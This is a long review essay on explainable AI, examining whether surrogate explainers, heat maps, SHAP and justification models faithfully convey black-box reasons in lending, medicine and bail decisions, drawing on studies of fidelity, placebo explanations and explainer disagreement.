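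The researchers chose these topics because people know more about one than the other. In a pilot study, 83% of participants reported more prior knowledge of reoffending than of forests. *Are Explanations Helpful?* judged explanations by whether they improved understanding of the model, awareness of its uncertainty, and *calibrated trust*, meaning that people trust the model when it is right and distrust it when it is wrong. The results differed greatly between the two topics. On forests, many of the explanations met none of these criteria. On reoffending, showing how much each factor contributed to the prediction met the most criteria, while showing a change that would reverse the prediction didn't seem to improve calibrated trust.

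Hatherley and colleagues report the improvement in understanding without mentioning this condition. Doctors know a lot about medicine, so the condition may not weaken the argument much for them. It matters more for the loan applicant, who may know nothing about credit scoring.

The 2021 experiments also provide little evidence about approximation. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) lists Wang and Yin's model as a logistic regression, which is simple enough for an analyst to calculate each factor's contribution exactly. Wang and Yin's longer follow-up, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, is better evidence for Hatherley and colleagues because it also covered complex models. Seeing the contributions of individual factors still helped people on topics they knew about.

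### Why readers need to know the subject

Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an explanation can't help someone who knows nothing about the subject to find a model's mistakes. Call the case X, the true answer Y and the model g, and suppose that someone calculates the explanation E from the model and the case alone. Then

P(Y | X, g, E) = P(Y | X, g)

Once the case and the model are given, the explanation adds no information about the true answer. This applies to surrogates such as LIME because they only imitate the model.

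Their example is an alien who can't read any human language but has to sort articles by topic. An explainer highlights "basketball" in an article that the model has labelled as sport. The alien can learn that the model puts articles containing this string of symbols under sport, and so get better at predicting the model's labels. But it can't tell whether the label is correct, whereas a human reader can because she knows what basketball is.

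The proof assumes that the displayed prediction already contains all the information the model can provide about the true answer. A bare "refuse" leaves out how close the decision was. If an explanation showed that the reasons for and against an applicant almost cancelled out, even a novice might rightly trust the refusal less. So the result is strongest where people already see the model's confidence along with its prediction.

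Someone who knows the subject can use an explanation to spot that a model relies on something irrelevant, or that it uses a relevant fact in the wrong direction, for example by treating more education as a sign that someone will reoffend. But that person's intuition can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues discuss a model for detecting fake hotel reviews that treats the word "Chicago" as an important clue. The clue makes sense because all the fake reviews were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood, but most people would think it a mistake.

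Chen and colleagues suggest including the model's track record in such explanations, for example that it is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important clue. This gives the reader evidence about the truth that doesn't come from the model. The bank could do the same with its letters, at least for loans it granted, by recording how often borrowers with a given set of reasons later defaulted.

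### Explanations that only raise confidence

People may also trust a system more just because it gives reasons. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues gave 30 people a mock-up of a diet app and asked them to plan meals for their mother, who disliked salad. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw placebo explanations, for example that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". On almost every question about trust, the typical answer was more favourable in both groups with explanations than in the group without.

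The app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but 4 of 10 did in each of the other groups. Even if explanations made no difference, a gap as large as 4 to 0 between two groups of ten would occur about 9% of the time. The placebo also had some content, a promise that people would get the best result from the recommended meal. All four people in the placebo group who chose salad said they wanted the best possible result for their mother.

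How an explanation looks can also affect how accurate people think a system is. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. Bad explanations don't always have the same effect, though. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs had won or lost, and fewer of them followed the AI when it came with a bogus explanation. The participants mostly kept to their own intuitions.

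In an experiment, extra confidence can easily look like better judgement. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made people agree with it more often, even a placebo, would appear to make them more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that results could differ with wrong advice.

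Hatherley and colleagues know that explanations can do harm. They cite experiments in which explanations made people more likely to follow a machine uncritically, and others in which people made worse decisions with explanations than without. They also cite a study in which explanations reduced overreliance. They propose slowing doctors down, for example by making them wait thirty seconds or record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Developers could also show several explanations instead of one. These ideas are sensible, but a hospital that adopts them relies on how it presents an explanation as well as on the explanation itself.

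### Evidence on fitted second models

Hatherley and colleagues describe post hoc explainers as systems that approximate a black box from its past inputs and outputs. This describes surrogates, but a heat map usually comes from the internal calculations of the network that made the prediction. The experiments by Senoner and colleagues and by Jabbour and colleagues used heat maps, so neither tested whether people benefit from a second model fitted to imitate the first. Heat maps can mislead too. Hatherley and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and others in which explainers produced plausible-looking results even for untrained networks.

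More recent evidence on heat maps is less encouraging than the radiologists' 4.7 points. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% when they saw its prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated only eight studies, or 16% of those they assessed, as having a low risk of bias. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, found that AI improved on people working without it in 76 of 87 comparisons, but that explanations and displays of uncertainty had mixed effects.

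There is much less evidence on fitted explainers. In one study from the imaging review, 118 people saw LIME explanations, heat maps or counterfactual images. The counterfactual images did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts.

A 2026 lung cancer study, *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Twenty doctors predicted whether treatment would control each patient's cancer, first alone and then with a model's prediction and its SHAP explanation. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%. But no group saw the prediction without the explanation, so the improvement may have come entirely from the prediction. The model was a logistic regression, which people can interpret without a surrogate.

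A better test for the bank would give some loan officers only the primary model's decision and others the surrogate's reasons as well. It would need many more than five wrong decisions. It would also need cases where the primary model is right but the surrogate gives the wrong reason, because those are the errors that Hatherley and colleagues expect people to be able to tolerate.

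## The view that trust should come from testing or justification

An experiment on loan officers would test whether they make better decisions, but not whether the surrogate gives the primary model's real reasons. Some researchers think faithfulness is irrelevant more generally. *Reliabilists* hold that people may trust a black box that has proved reliable, even if no one can explain it. Others hold that people need good reasons for a decision, which may differ from the reasons that produced it.

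### Trusting a model as people trust a drug

Researchers still don't fully understand how paracetamol (acetaminophen) relieves pain, but doctors trust it because many randomised trials have shown that it is safe and effective. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that medical AI should meet the same standard. They would validate each system on as many different populations as possible instead of requiring an explanation for each output. They add that researchers rarely test how well explanations perform.

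A drug trial randomly assigns patients to treatments so that, on average, the groups are alike in age, severity of illness and everything else that might affect recovery. If one group does better, the drug is the likely cause, and we can conclude this without knowing how it works. A trial of a diagnostic model could randomly assign patients to doctors with or without the model. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) credits the philosopher Alex John London with insisting that such trials should measure patients' health, because better diagnoses don't always make patients healthier.

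Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, explain why a process that nobody can follow might still justify belief. They write about computer simulations, which have too many steps for a person to check. On their theory, *computational reliabilism*, a researcher may believe a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that most of its results are trustworthy. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a good espresso makes it more likely that the next cup will be good if the machine is reliable, but not if a bad machine made it by luck.

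Researchers can show that a simulation is reliable by checking that it solves its equations correctly, that its results match measurements, and that differently built models give the same result. They can also look at how well similar methods have worked before. Durán and Formanek also count expert knowledge, but consider it weak evidence on its own. Researchers must also be able to defend the checks themselves, which Goldman's original theory did not require.

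A high score isn't enough to justify trust on this theory. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) illustrates this with a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photos to distinguish people convicted of crimes, or wanted for them, from people with no convictions. Its AUC was 0.954, which means that, given one photo from each group, it would rate the "criminal" as more criminal about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the original result was not just overfitting. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and no accepted science connects it to the shape of a face.

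This objection is easy to make because everyone knows that the network used only faces. The bank's model has hundreds of inputs, and someone would have to find out which ones it relies on before asking whether relying on them makes sense. An explainer could help identify those inputs, so even a reliabilist may find one useful.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Grote points out that a drug's effects usually carry over to patients outside the trial, provided the trial included people like them, but a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. A different camera or mix of patients may be enough to cause this. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand produced many images it could not grade.

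A model can also succeed for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. Grote describes a study of models that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. Such a model could do well in a trial at any hospital where those clues happened to accompany the disease.

Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, and gives IBM's Watson for Oncology as an example. It did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' judgements. (Those doctors may simply have had different treatment practices, so this doesn't show how often Watson was wrong.)

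Ghassemi and colleagues sensibly call for diverse populations, but this only covers the differences that someone thinks to include. Suppose a model is right about 950 of 1,000 patients in a trial. Forty of the 1,000 were scanned on an older machine, and the model is wrong about all forty. It is right about 950 of the other 960, or 99%. The next patient scanned on the older machine will hear that the model is 95% accurate, even though it was wrong about every trial patient scanned on that machine. Reporting accuracy separately for each machine would expose the problem, but only if someone suspected that the machine mattered.

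Deborah Mayo's idea of severe testing addresses this weakness. A claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed an error if there were one. The trial above is a poor test of the claim that the model works on every machine, because the overall result would look good even if the model always failed on one of them. In *The AI/ML Wars*, Mayo suggests testing the explainer as well as the black box, and quotes the researcher David Watson's complaint that explanation methods don't even estimate their own error rates. She would use explainers to probe models and contest their decisions, which may not require imitating the black box closely.

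Mayo also warns against comparing success rates without asking which cases they come from. If a machine succeeds in 90% of operations and a surgeon in 80%, the surgeon may be getting the harder patients. In the made-up figures below, the surgeon is better at both kinds of operation.

| | Machine | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Easier operations | 84 of 90 (93%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Harder operations | 6 of 10 (60%) | 61 of 80 (76%) |
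| All operations | 90 of 100 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

Randomisation would make this comparison fair, but the results would still be averages. Mayo gives an example of how relying on averages can be unfair to an individual. When the pandemic prevented exams in England, an algorithm helped to set A-level grades. It took account of each school's past results, which lowered the grades of students from less advantaged areas. Even if such grades were accurate on average, an excellent student at a weak school could fairly complain that their grade reflected other people's work.

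### Testing the model together with its user

A doctor or loan officer usually makes the final decision, so an accurate model doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI. Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate, and put in less effort. In another experiment, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time without AI and 53.9% with a system that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the system's answer was different.

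Buijsman concludes that even people who care only about outcomes have reason to want explanations. The two experiments support the more modest conclusion that trials should test the model with the people who will use it, and a reliabilist can accept this. Buijsman concedes that the usual kinds of explanation have made little difference in experiments, though a few designed for a particular task have helped. He also concedes that if a black box still leads to better results, people who care only about outcomes have no reason to object to it.

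Grote compares reliabilism with post hoc explanation and interpretable models by asking whether each helps ensure that a model will work in new settings and that doctors will use it well. He thinks that computational reliabilism identifies the right checks but is too vague about how to carry them out or how accurate a model must be. On one version of the definition, a model could count as reliable just for being slightly better than a bad predecessor. Durán adds many more signs of reliability in a 2025 chapter, but admits that the chapter doesn't identify precisely which ones matter in particular cases.

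Grote prefers neural networks with interpretable parts. His main example is a network, from a team that included Rudin, that assesses breast lesions by comparing their edges with examples that radiologists have marked. Radiologists had an AUC of 0.91 and the network had about 0.84. Given one malignant and one benign lesion, the network would rank them the wrong way round about 16% of the time, compared with 9% for the radiologists. Grote describes the network's performance as close to the radiologists', but acknowledges that it is unclear how an ordinary neural network would compare, or whether the design reduces diagnostic errors in practice.

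### The chemotherapy case

Grote thinks doctors should tell patients how a system works in general, rather than interpret explanations of its outputs for them. Muralidharan and colleagues think patients need more than evidence of reliability. They imagine a doctor who says, "Trust me, I have known you for the past thirty years", and recommends the treatment that is in fact best for the patient. The patient has good grounds to believe him, but he has still made a decision that should be hers. To make it herself, she needs to understand why the treatment fits her values.

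In their main example, Alice has advanced cancer and a few months to live. She wants to see her granddaughter, who is due in about six months. A black-box algorithm recommends palliative care, because its developers trained it to maximise quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by how good they are. Her doctor, Bob, would have chosen chemotherapy, but he knows that the algorithm's recommendations lead to better results on average than doctors' unaided judgement. Neither Alice nor Bob can tell whether the recommendation suits her.

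Muralidharan and colleagues propose adding a second model, called *Justifiable AI*, that would write one or more arguments for the recommendation, whether or not the black box had used them. In Alice's case, the argument is that chemotherapy would extend her life by only six months and moderately reduce its quality. Bob checks this against her condition and what is known about the treatment. Alice says she would accept the discomfort to be at the birth. They can see that the argument doesn't fit her aims, and she chooses chemotherapy.

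In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic and colleagues defend the same goal using philosophy's distinction between *motivating reasons*, which moved someone to act, and *normative reasons*, which would make the act right. Explainers are supposed to provide motivating reasons and usually fail, but on this view a patient mainly needs normative ones.

A second example from Muralidharan and colleagues shows how a faithful explanation could do harm. Hal also has cancer, and an explainer correctly shows that the black box recommended palliative care largely because he plays badminton. He might reject the advice as absurd, even though palliative care is better for him because he loves food and chemotherapy would probably cause nausea, mouth sores and loss of appetite. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that once he has heard this reasoning, he has little reason to reject the recommendation.

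The badminton matters if Hal and his doctor must rely on the black box for part of the argument, such as how much time chemotherapy would give him. In that case, it is a reason to doubt the black box. If they can check the whole argument themselves, the argument is enough to support the decision, and the black box has only suggested an option.

Alice's case has a similar gap. The black box may have recommended palliative care because something in her records indicated that chemotherapy would not keep her alive until the birth. Muralidharan and colleagues raise this possibility when they discuss the black box on its own. Adding a second model doesn't rule it out, because the second model's calculation may differ from the first's. Unless Bob can confirm the six months independently, Alice could go through chemotherapy and still miss the birth.

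### Convincing arguments for wrong decisions

The argument that Alice hears also has a flaw. She has less than six months to live without chemotherapy, so six more months would more than double her remaining time. Palliative care would give her more QALYs only if chemotherapy cut her average quality of life by more than half. For example, four months at a quality of 0.8 are worth 3.2 months of perfect health, and ten months with chemotherapy would be worth more than that at any average quality above 0.32. A "moderate" reduction is therefore not enough to support the recommendation on the measure that the black box was trained to maximise. The error does Alice no harm because she rejects the argument anyway, but a patient with no milestone to live for might have accepted it.

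A language model that has to defend every recommendation may defend the wrong ones almost as convincingly as the right ones. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right, and the second model writes a convincing argument for 90% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. Patients hear 72 convincing arguments for right recommendations and 16 for wrong ones. Recommendations with a convincing argument are therefore right about 82% of the time, barely more than the 80% for all recommendations.

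The organisation that runs the second model may also want people to accept its decisions. Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, point out that most research on explanations assumes that designers are willing to reveal a system's weaknesses, which may not be true of a company facing an audit. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) warns that someone could discourage people from contesting an unjustifiable decision by offering a rational-sounding basis for it.

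Zhou and Joachims suggest that statistics for the whole system may be better than explanations for judging whether its decisions are fair. A bank might refuse one applicant because her debts are 35% of her income, but approve another whose debts are 40%. The letter explaining the refusal would seem reasonable until someone compared the two cases.

Babic and colleagues also consider overall patterns, such as an imagined kidney queue in which fifty White patients in their fifties, all in poor health, are ahead of fifty Black patients in their twenties, all in good health. They find it hard to see how anyone could justify this order, except perhaps if it had come from a lottery. They also think people should generally not automate justifications, because facts alone can't settle which values should come first. Julian Savulescu co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one that proposed using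 a second model to write justifications.

### What a refused applicant needs to know

Alice can act on a good argument from any source because she can overrule the black box. The loan applicant can't overrule the model, so a sensible argument that the model never used helps her no more than a surrogate's unfaithful reasons would. Such an argument wouldn't meet the lender's legal duty either. Buijsman points out more generally that people can't properly challenge the reasoning behind a decision without knowing what led to it.

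Babic and colleagues compare justification to an appeal in court, where judges assess the trial judge's written reasons without asking what privately motivated the decision. But the trial judge wrote those reasons, whereas an explanation from a second model is like an opinion written by a clerk who had no part in the ruling. The applicant could refute the whole explanation without changing anything that the primary model used.

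Another of their examples supports finding out which factors a model actually uses. They describe a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating organs that is fair except that it penalises patients who drive red sports cars. They use it to show that understanding an algorithm doesn't always make people trust it. But people are right to distrust this one, and they know this only because they can see the rule. They wouldn't have seen it if a second model had instead given them a sensible argument for each allocation.

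Justification is more promising where a person really makes the decision. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, a 2026 article on lessons from Singapore, proposes judging medical AI by whether it can be justified when nobody can explain it. Buijsman would avoid systems in which people only check a machine's decisions. Black boxes would have supporting roles, so that the person who decides can explain the decision without referring to the machine. A loan officer who worked this way could give the applicant the actual reasons for a decision, because those reasons would be the officer's own.

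## Whether matching a model's outputs reveals its reasons

When a model decides on a loan application instead of a loan officer, the bank has to find out what the model's reasons were. Often the bank knows only how closely the explainer's outputs match the model's, and the outputs can match very closely even if every reason the explainer gives is wrong.

### Two facts that usually go together

Suppose again that the bank's primary model refuses everyone with a missed payment and uses no other information, while the explainer refuses everyone with a high card balance. Of 1,000 applicants, 950 have either both a missed payment and a high card balance or neither.

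| | High balance | No high balance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 280 | 20 | 300 |
| No missed payment | 30 | 670 | 700 |

The two models give the same output for 950 of the 1,000 applicants, so fidelity is 95%. But none of the 300 people whom the primary model refuses would learn the real reason. Of these, 280 would read that their balances were too high, which had nothing to do with the decision. The other 20 would get no explanation, because the explainer would approve them.

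The bank can discover this by changing the inputs to the primary model. If an analyst lowers the balances of the 280 applicants who have both facts on record and reruns the model, the model still refuses all 280. If the analyst restores the balances and deletes the missed payments, it approves all 280. The explainer would approve them in the first case and refuse them in the second.

Past decisions are much less useful, because a rule about balances and a rule about payments give the same output for applicants who have both facts or neither. The rules give different outputs only for the 50 applicants with one fact but not the other. The explainer is wrong about all 50, but these look like ordinary errors when only its overall accuracy of 95% is reported.

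Changing inputs can mislead too. The altered applicant may be unlike anyone in the model's training data, and the model's output may then mean little. Some decisions also have more than one sufficient cause. If the model refused anyone with a missed payment or a low income, an applicant with both would still be refused after the analyst corrected either one. Changing one fact at a time would suggest that neither mattered, so the analyst would have to change both at once.

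### High fidelity and misplaced trust

An explainer can match all of a model's outputs and still name the wrong input as the reason for them. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) prove this in *How do I fool you?* with two inputs that always have the same value. The model uses one and the explainer uses the other, so their outputs never differ.

They then tested how such explanations affect people. They built a model for bail decisions from the records of about 32,000 American defendants. It used race and gender, which the law students they surveyed thought it should not use, and ignored past jail terms and missed court dates, which the students considered most relevant. The model was itself a set of readable rules, so the researchers could show it directly to some participants.

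In the main study, 41 law students each saw either the model or one of three explanations of it, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation using race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation using none of these four facts | 97.3% | 70% |
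| Explanation using jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. Fidelity scores didn't distinguish the explanations, since the most misleading one scored within a percentage point of the honest one. The researchers had also warned participants that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but this evidently didn't help much. These researchers made explanations misleading on purpose, but a surrogate could also leave out race by accident if other facts predicted the outputs almost as well. This would be the reverse of the COMPAS dispute, in which a second model included race as a factor although the score may not use it.

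Six more students could ask for different explanations, such as how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. The group is tiny, but the result makes sense, because someone who asks about race directly doesn't need a summary to mention it.

### Equally good models with different reasons

These explanations came from an experiment designed to mislead. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) tested how often models agree on a decision for different reasons when no one intends it. Thackshanaramana trained five standard models, four built from decision trees and one logistic regression, on each of 24 datasets. For cases where all five made the same prediction, Thackshanaramana used SHAP to rank the inputs by how much they contributed, then compared the rankings of each pair of models.

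In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. When a tree-based model and the regression agreed on the prediction, at least one of their three most important inputs differed in 87.6% of cases.

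The differences could matter a great deal to the people concerned. On census data about income, a tree-based model called XGBoost relied mostly on marital status, family relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression relied mostly on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would investigate the regression but might pass XGBoost, even for people who got the same prediction from both models.

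A linear surrogate for a tree-based black box is in a similar position. A linear model gives an input the same weight whatever the other inputs are, whereas a tree can use income one way for homeowners and another way for tenants. Thackshanaramana argues that more data would not close this gap if inputs interact. Still, the 35.4% figure does not estimate how often surrogates give wrong reasons, because the models compared learned from the true outcomes rather than from each other and only had to agree on a yes or a no. One might have been nearly certain and the other undecided.

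Thackshanaramana trained pairs of XGBoost models on identical data with different random seeds and found that their rankings matched perfectly, while agreement between XGBoost and logistic regression fell below 0.5 in 61.9% of cases. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so changing the seed probably produced the same model twice, which makes the perfect match weak evidence that models of the same kind agree. In a separate comparison, agreement between pairs of neural networks fell below 0.5 in 34.4% of cases, so models of the same kind can differ too.

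Thackshanaramana suggests that organisations report an explanation with confidence only if several equally good models give similar rankings. This would help a bank that is still choosing a model, because it shows how much the reasons depend on the choice. It is less relevant to an applicant the bank has already refused, because she is entitled to the reasons behind that refusal even if four other models would have produced different ones.

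### Conflicting explanations of the same model

Different explanation methods can also give conflicting reasons for the same model decision, as Krishna, Han and colleagues found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that their results show median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods widely treated as interchangeable. *XALIGN* (2026) adds that the data scientists Krishna's team interviewed often met such conflicts at work but had no streamlined way to make sense of them.

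Two explanation methods can conflict without either being wrong. One may measure how the output responds to a tiny change in an input, while the other measures how far the input moves the output from its average. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends checking that both methods compute the same quantity, from the same starting point and with little approximation error, before concluding that they really disagree.

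Correlated inputs are a common reason that explanation methods disagree. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that this can happen even when the model uses each input separately. Some methods credit an input only for how the model uses it, while others also credit it for what can be inferred from it about other inputs. In the bank example, the first approach would give card balances no credit, while the second would give them a lot because a high balance makes a missed payment much more likely. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs the first approach.

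*Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that a disagreement score can count two models as disagreeing when they have picked different but highly correlated inputs. The difference is trivial if one explanation names monthly income and the other names annual income, but it matters if one names missed payments and the other names card balances, because an applicant can pay down her card without changing her payment history.

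### When the explainer lacks the right input

An explainer may have to use a substitute for the information the model used. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, studied six neural networks they had trained to score school essays. Three scored expression and three scored conventions, each for a different writing task. The networks read the full essay, but the surrogates, which were trained to match the networks' scores, received only 61 measurements of it, such as sentence length and the variety of words. The best surrogates were random forests, which combine many decision trees. On essays held back for testing, they matched the networks' scores with an R² between 0.81 and 0.95.

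A random forest is itself hard to interpret, so Hemenway and Wolfe used SHAP to find out which measurements mattered to it. Measurements that corresponded to the scoring guide accounted for 90% to 95% of the importance for expression, but only 12% to 18% for conventions.

The networks may have been scoring conventions on the wrong things, but the 61 measurements covered grammar and punctuation too crudely to tell. The grammar count, for example, looked only for certain errors of agreement between subject and verb. If a network's scores reflected other mistakes, the surrogate would have to predict them from whatever else tends to accompany those mistakes, such as simple sentences. High fidelity can't show whether the network was responding to the mistakes or to the simple sentences. Hemenway and Wolfe caution that a surrogate does not reveal the original model's internal reasoning. One could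 learn more by correcting only the grammar in some essays and running the networks again.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) proposes a demanding test of explanations. If an explanation correctly describes how a model uses each input, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from the explanation alone.

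The test is easiest to follow for *partial dependence curves*, which show how a model's average output changes with one input. To draw the curve for income, an analyst sets everyone's income to $20,000, leaves the other facts as they are, and averages the model's outputs. The analyst then repeats this for other incomes. To rebuild the output for a new applicant, Selbæk and Hammer read each curve at her value and add up the results:

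rebuilt output = average output + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + cₚ(xₚ)

Here xⱼ is her value for input j, and cⱼ is the curve for that input, shifted so that its average is zero. They then calculate R² between the rebuilt outputs and the model's real ones, on cases not used to produce the explanation. They fit only the overall level, because a learning algorithm given the same curves might fill in information that the explanation lacked and so raise the explanation's score.

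Selbæk and Hammer also applied the test to three other methods. Accumulated local effects (ALE) also produces curves, but it uses only small changes near people's real values. SHAP and LIME produce separate numbers for each case, so the researchers averaged the numbers for people with similar values to make a curve for each input.

### Why related facts spoil the sum

Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the inputs are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best summary of the model among summaries that treat each input separately. For example, suppose a model deducts 10 points from applicants who have both a missed payment and a high balance, and nothing from anyone else. To draw the curve for missed payments, the analyst marks all 1,000 applicants as having a missed payment. The 310 with high balances lose 10 points, so the average deduction is 3.1.

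If the two facts were unrelated, 31% of the people who had really missed a payment would have high balances, the same share as everyone else. Their average deduction would also be 3.1, so the curve would be the best possible guess from missed payments alone. The same would be true of the curve for balances. Because the facts were unrelated, adding the curves would not count anything twice or leave out anything that separate curves could express. The sum would still capture only 47% of the variation in deductions, because no sum of separate curves can express "only if both".

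In the table of 1,000 applicants, however, the two facts are closely related. Of the 300 people who missed a payment, 280 have high balances, so their average deduction is 9.3 points. The curve gives 3.1 because the analyst drew it for an imaginary population in which people with missed payments are no more likely than others to have high balances. For an applicant with both facts, the rebuilt deduction is about 7 points instead of 10. R² is 0.81, while the best sum of two curves would reach 0.94.

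### Which methods did best

Selbæk and Hammer used four kinds of black box, 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs, with 20 random splits of the data. The table gives the average R² on the real datasets, first with the curves added as they were and then after a regression adjusted each curve's weight.

| Method | Curves added as they were | Curves reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
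| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

SHAP scored better than partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets. Partial dependence scored better on all five synthetic designs with independent inputs, as the proof implies, but only by 0.005 on average. ALE and partial dependence scored too closely to separate on the real data. LIME scored poorly largely because its curves were too flat, which is why reweighting helped it most.

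Selbæk and Hammer think their results are some evidence against Rudin's view that people should replace black boxes. At predicting the true outcomes, the black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a readable additive model and 0.895 for the predictor rebuilt from SHAP. They conclude that a black box with explanations keeps the extra accuracy and conveys nearly as much as the readable model would. But Rudin could cite the same figures, because the readable model was only 0.017 behind and its explanations would be its actual calculations. Selbæk and Hammer accept that the debate also depends on whether people can audit and contest decisions, which their score doesn't measure.

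### A stricter score that still measures fidelity

The test measures how well the rebuilt outputs match the model's, so it can also give a high score to an explanation that names the wrong facts, if those facts are correlated with the ones the model uses. In the bank example, where the primary model uses only missed payments, an explanation that named only card balances would have an R² of 0.76, higher than the average for partial dependence on the real datasets.

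Partial dependence would get this example right, because it changes the inputs. If the analyst gives everyone a high balance, the model still refuses the same 300 people, so the curve for balances is flat. The method can therefore find the real reason, but a high R² doesn't prove that it has.

One of Selbæk and Hammer's own checks supports the same conclusion. They made curves without any explanation method, by averaging the black box's outputs among people with similar values of each input. In the bank example, such a curve would show refusals rising steeply with card balance. After reweighting, which can remove some of this false credit, the curves had an average R² of 0.781. This was below all three methods in the comparison, but only 0.024 below partial dependence and 0.042 below SHAP, so most of the score was available without any attempt to find out what the model used.

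### Scores that miss a damaged explanation

Selbæk and Hammer tested whether five of the many existing scores for explanation quality could be used to detect a bad explanation. They damaged explanations by adding random noise to the curves or by shuffling the values within each curve. After shuffling, the effect of a $100,000 income might be assigned to an income of $20,000. The table shows how often each score was higher for the intact explanation than for the damaged one, where guessing would give 50%.

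| Score | Noise as large as the curve's own variation | Shuffled curve |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's R² | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 88.7% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 36.1% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 33.3% | 28.3% |

Sparseness and complexity scores are better when an explanation gives most of the credit to a few inputs. Noise can exaggerate the effect of one input and make the explanation look simpler, so the damaged explanation usually scored better. Infidelity compares the explanation with the model's response to small random changes in its inputs. It worked for noise but usually failed on shuffled curves. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this failure to infidelity depending mostly on the size of the effects, which shuffling doesn't change.

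Faithfulness correlation did slightly better than Selbæk and Hammer's own score, but the difference was too small to show that it is better. It replaces some of the inputs with average values and checks whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies. This should expose the explainer that names card balances, since replacing the balances wouldn't change the output. But the experiment didn't test this, because Selbæk and Hammer damaged each input's curve separately and never moved credit between correlated inputs. Even the scores that did well might therefore miss this mistake.

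### Training the two models together

An analyst who can't get the explainer to match the black box could instead change the black box. Acun and Nasraoui (2025), in *Pre-hoc and Co-hoc Explainability*, propose two ways to do this. In the pre-hoc version, they train a logistic regression to predict the outcomes and then leave it fixed. They train the black box to be accurate and also to stay close to the regression's outputs. In the co-hoc version, they train both models at once by minimising

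black box's errors + explainer's errors + λ × disagreement between their outputs

plus terms that keep the models' weights small. A larger λ puts more pressure on the two models to agree.

One of their datasets contains 10,459 applications for home equity credit. It comes from the FICO competition that Rudin's team entered with an interpretable model. The table gives both accuracy and fidelity as AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

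| Training | Black box's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Black box trained alone | 0.770 | 0.773 |
| Pre-hoc | 0.770 | 0.845 |
| Co-hoc | 0.774 | 0.857 |

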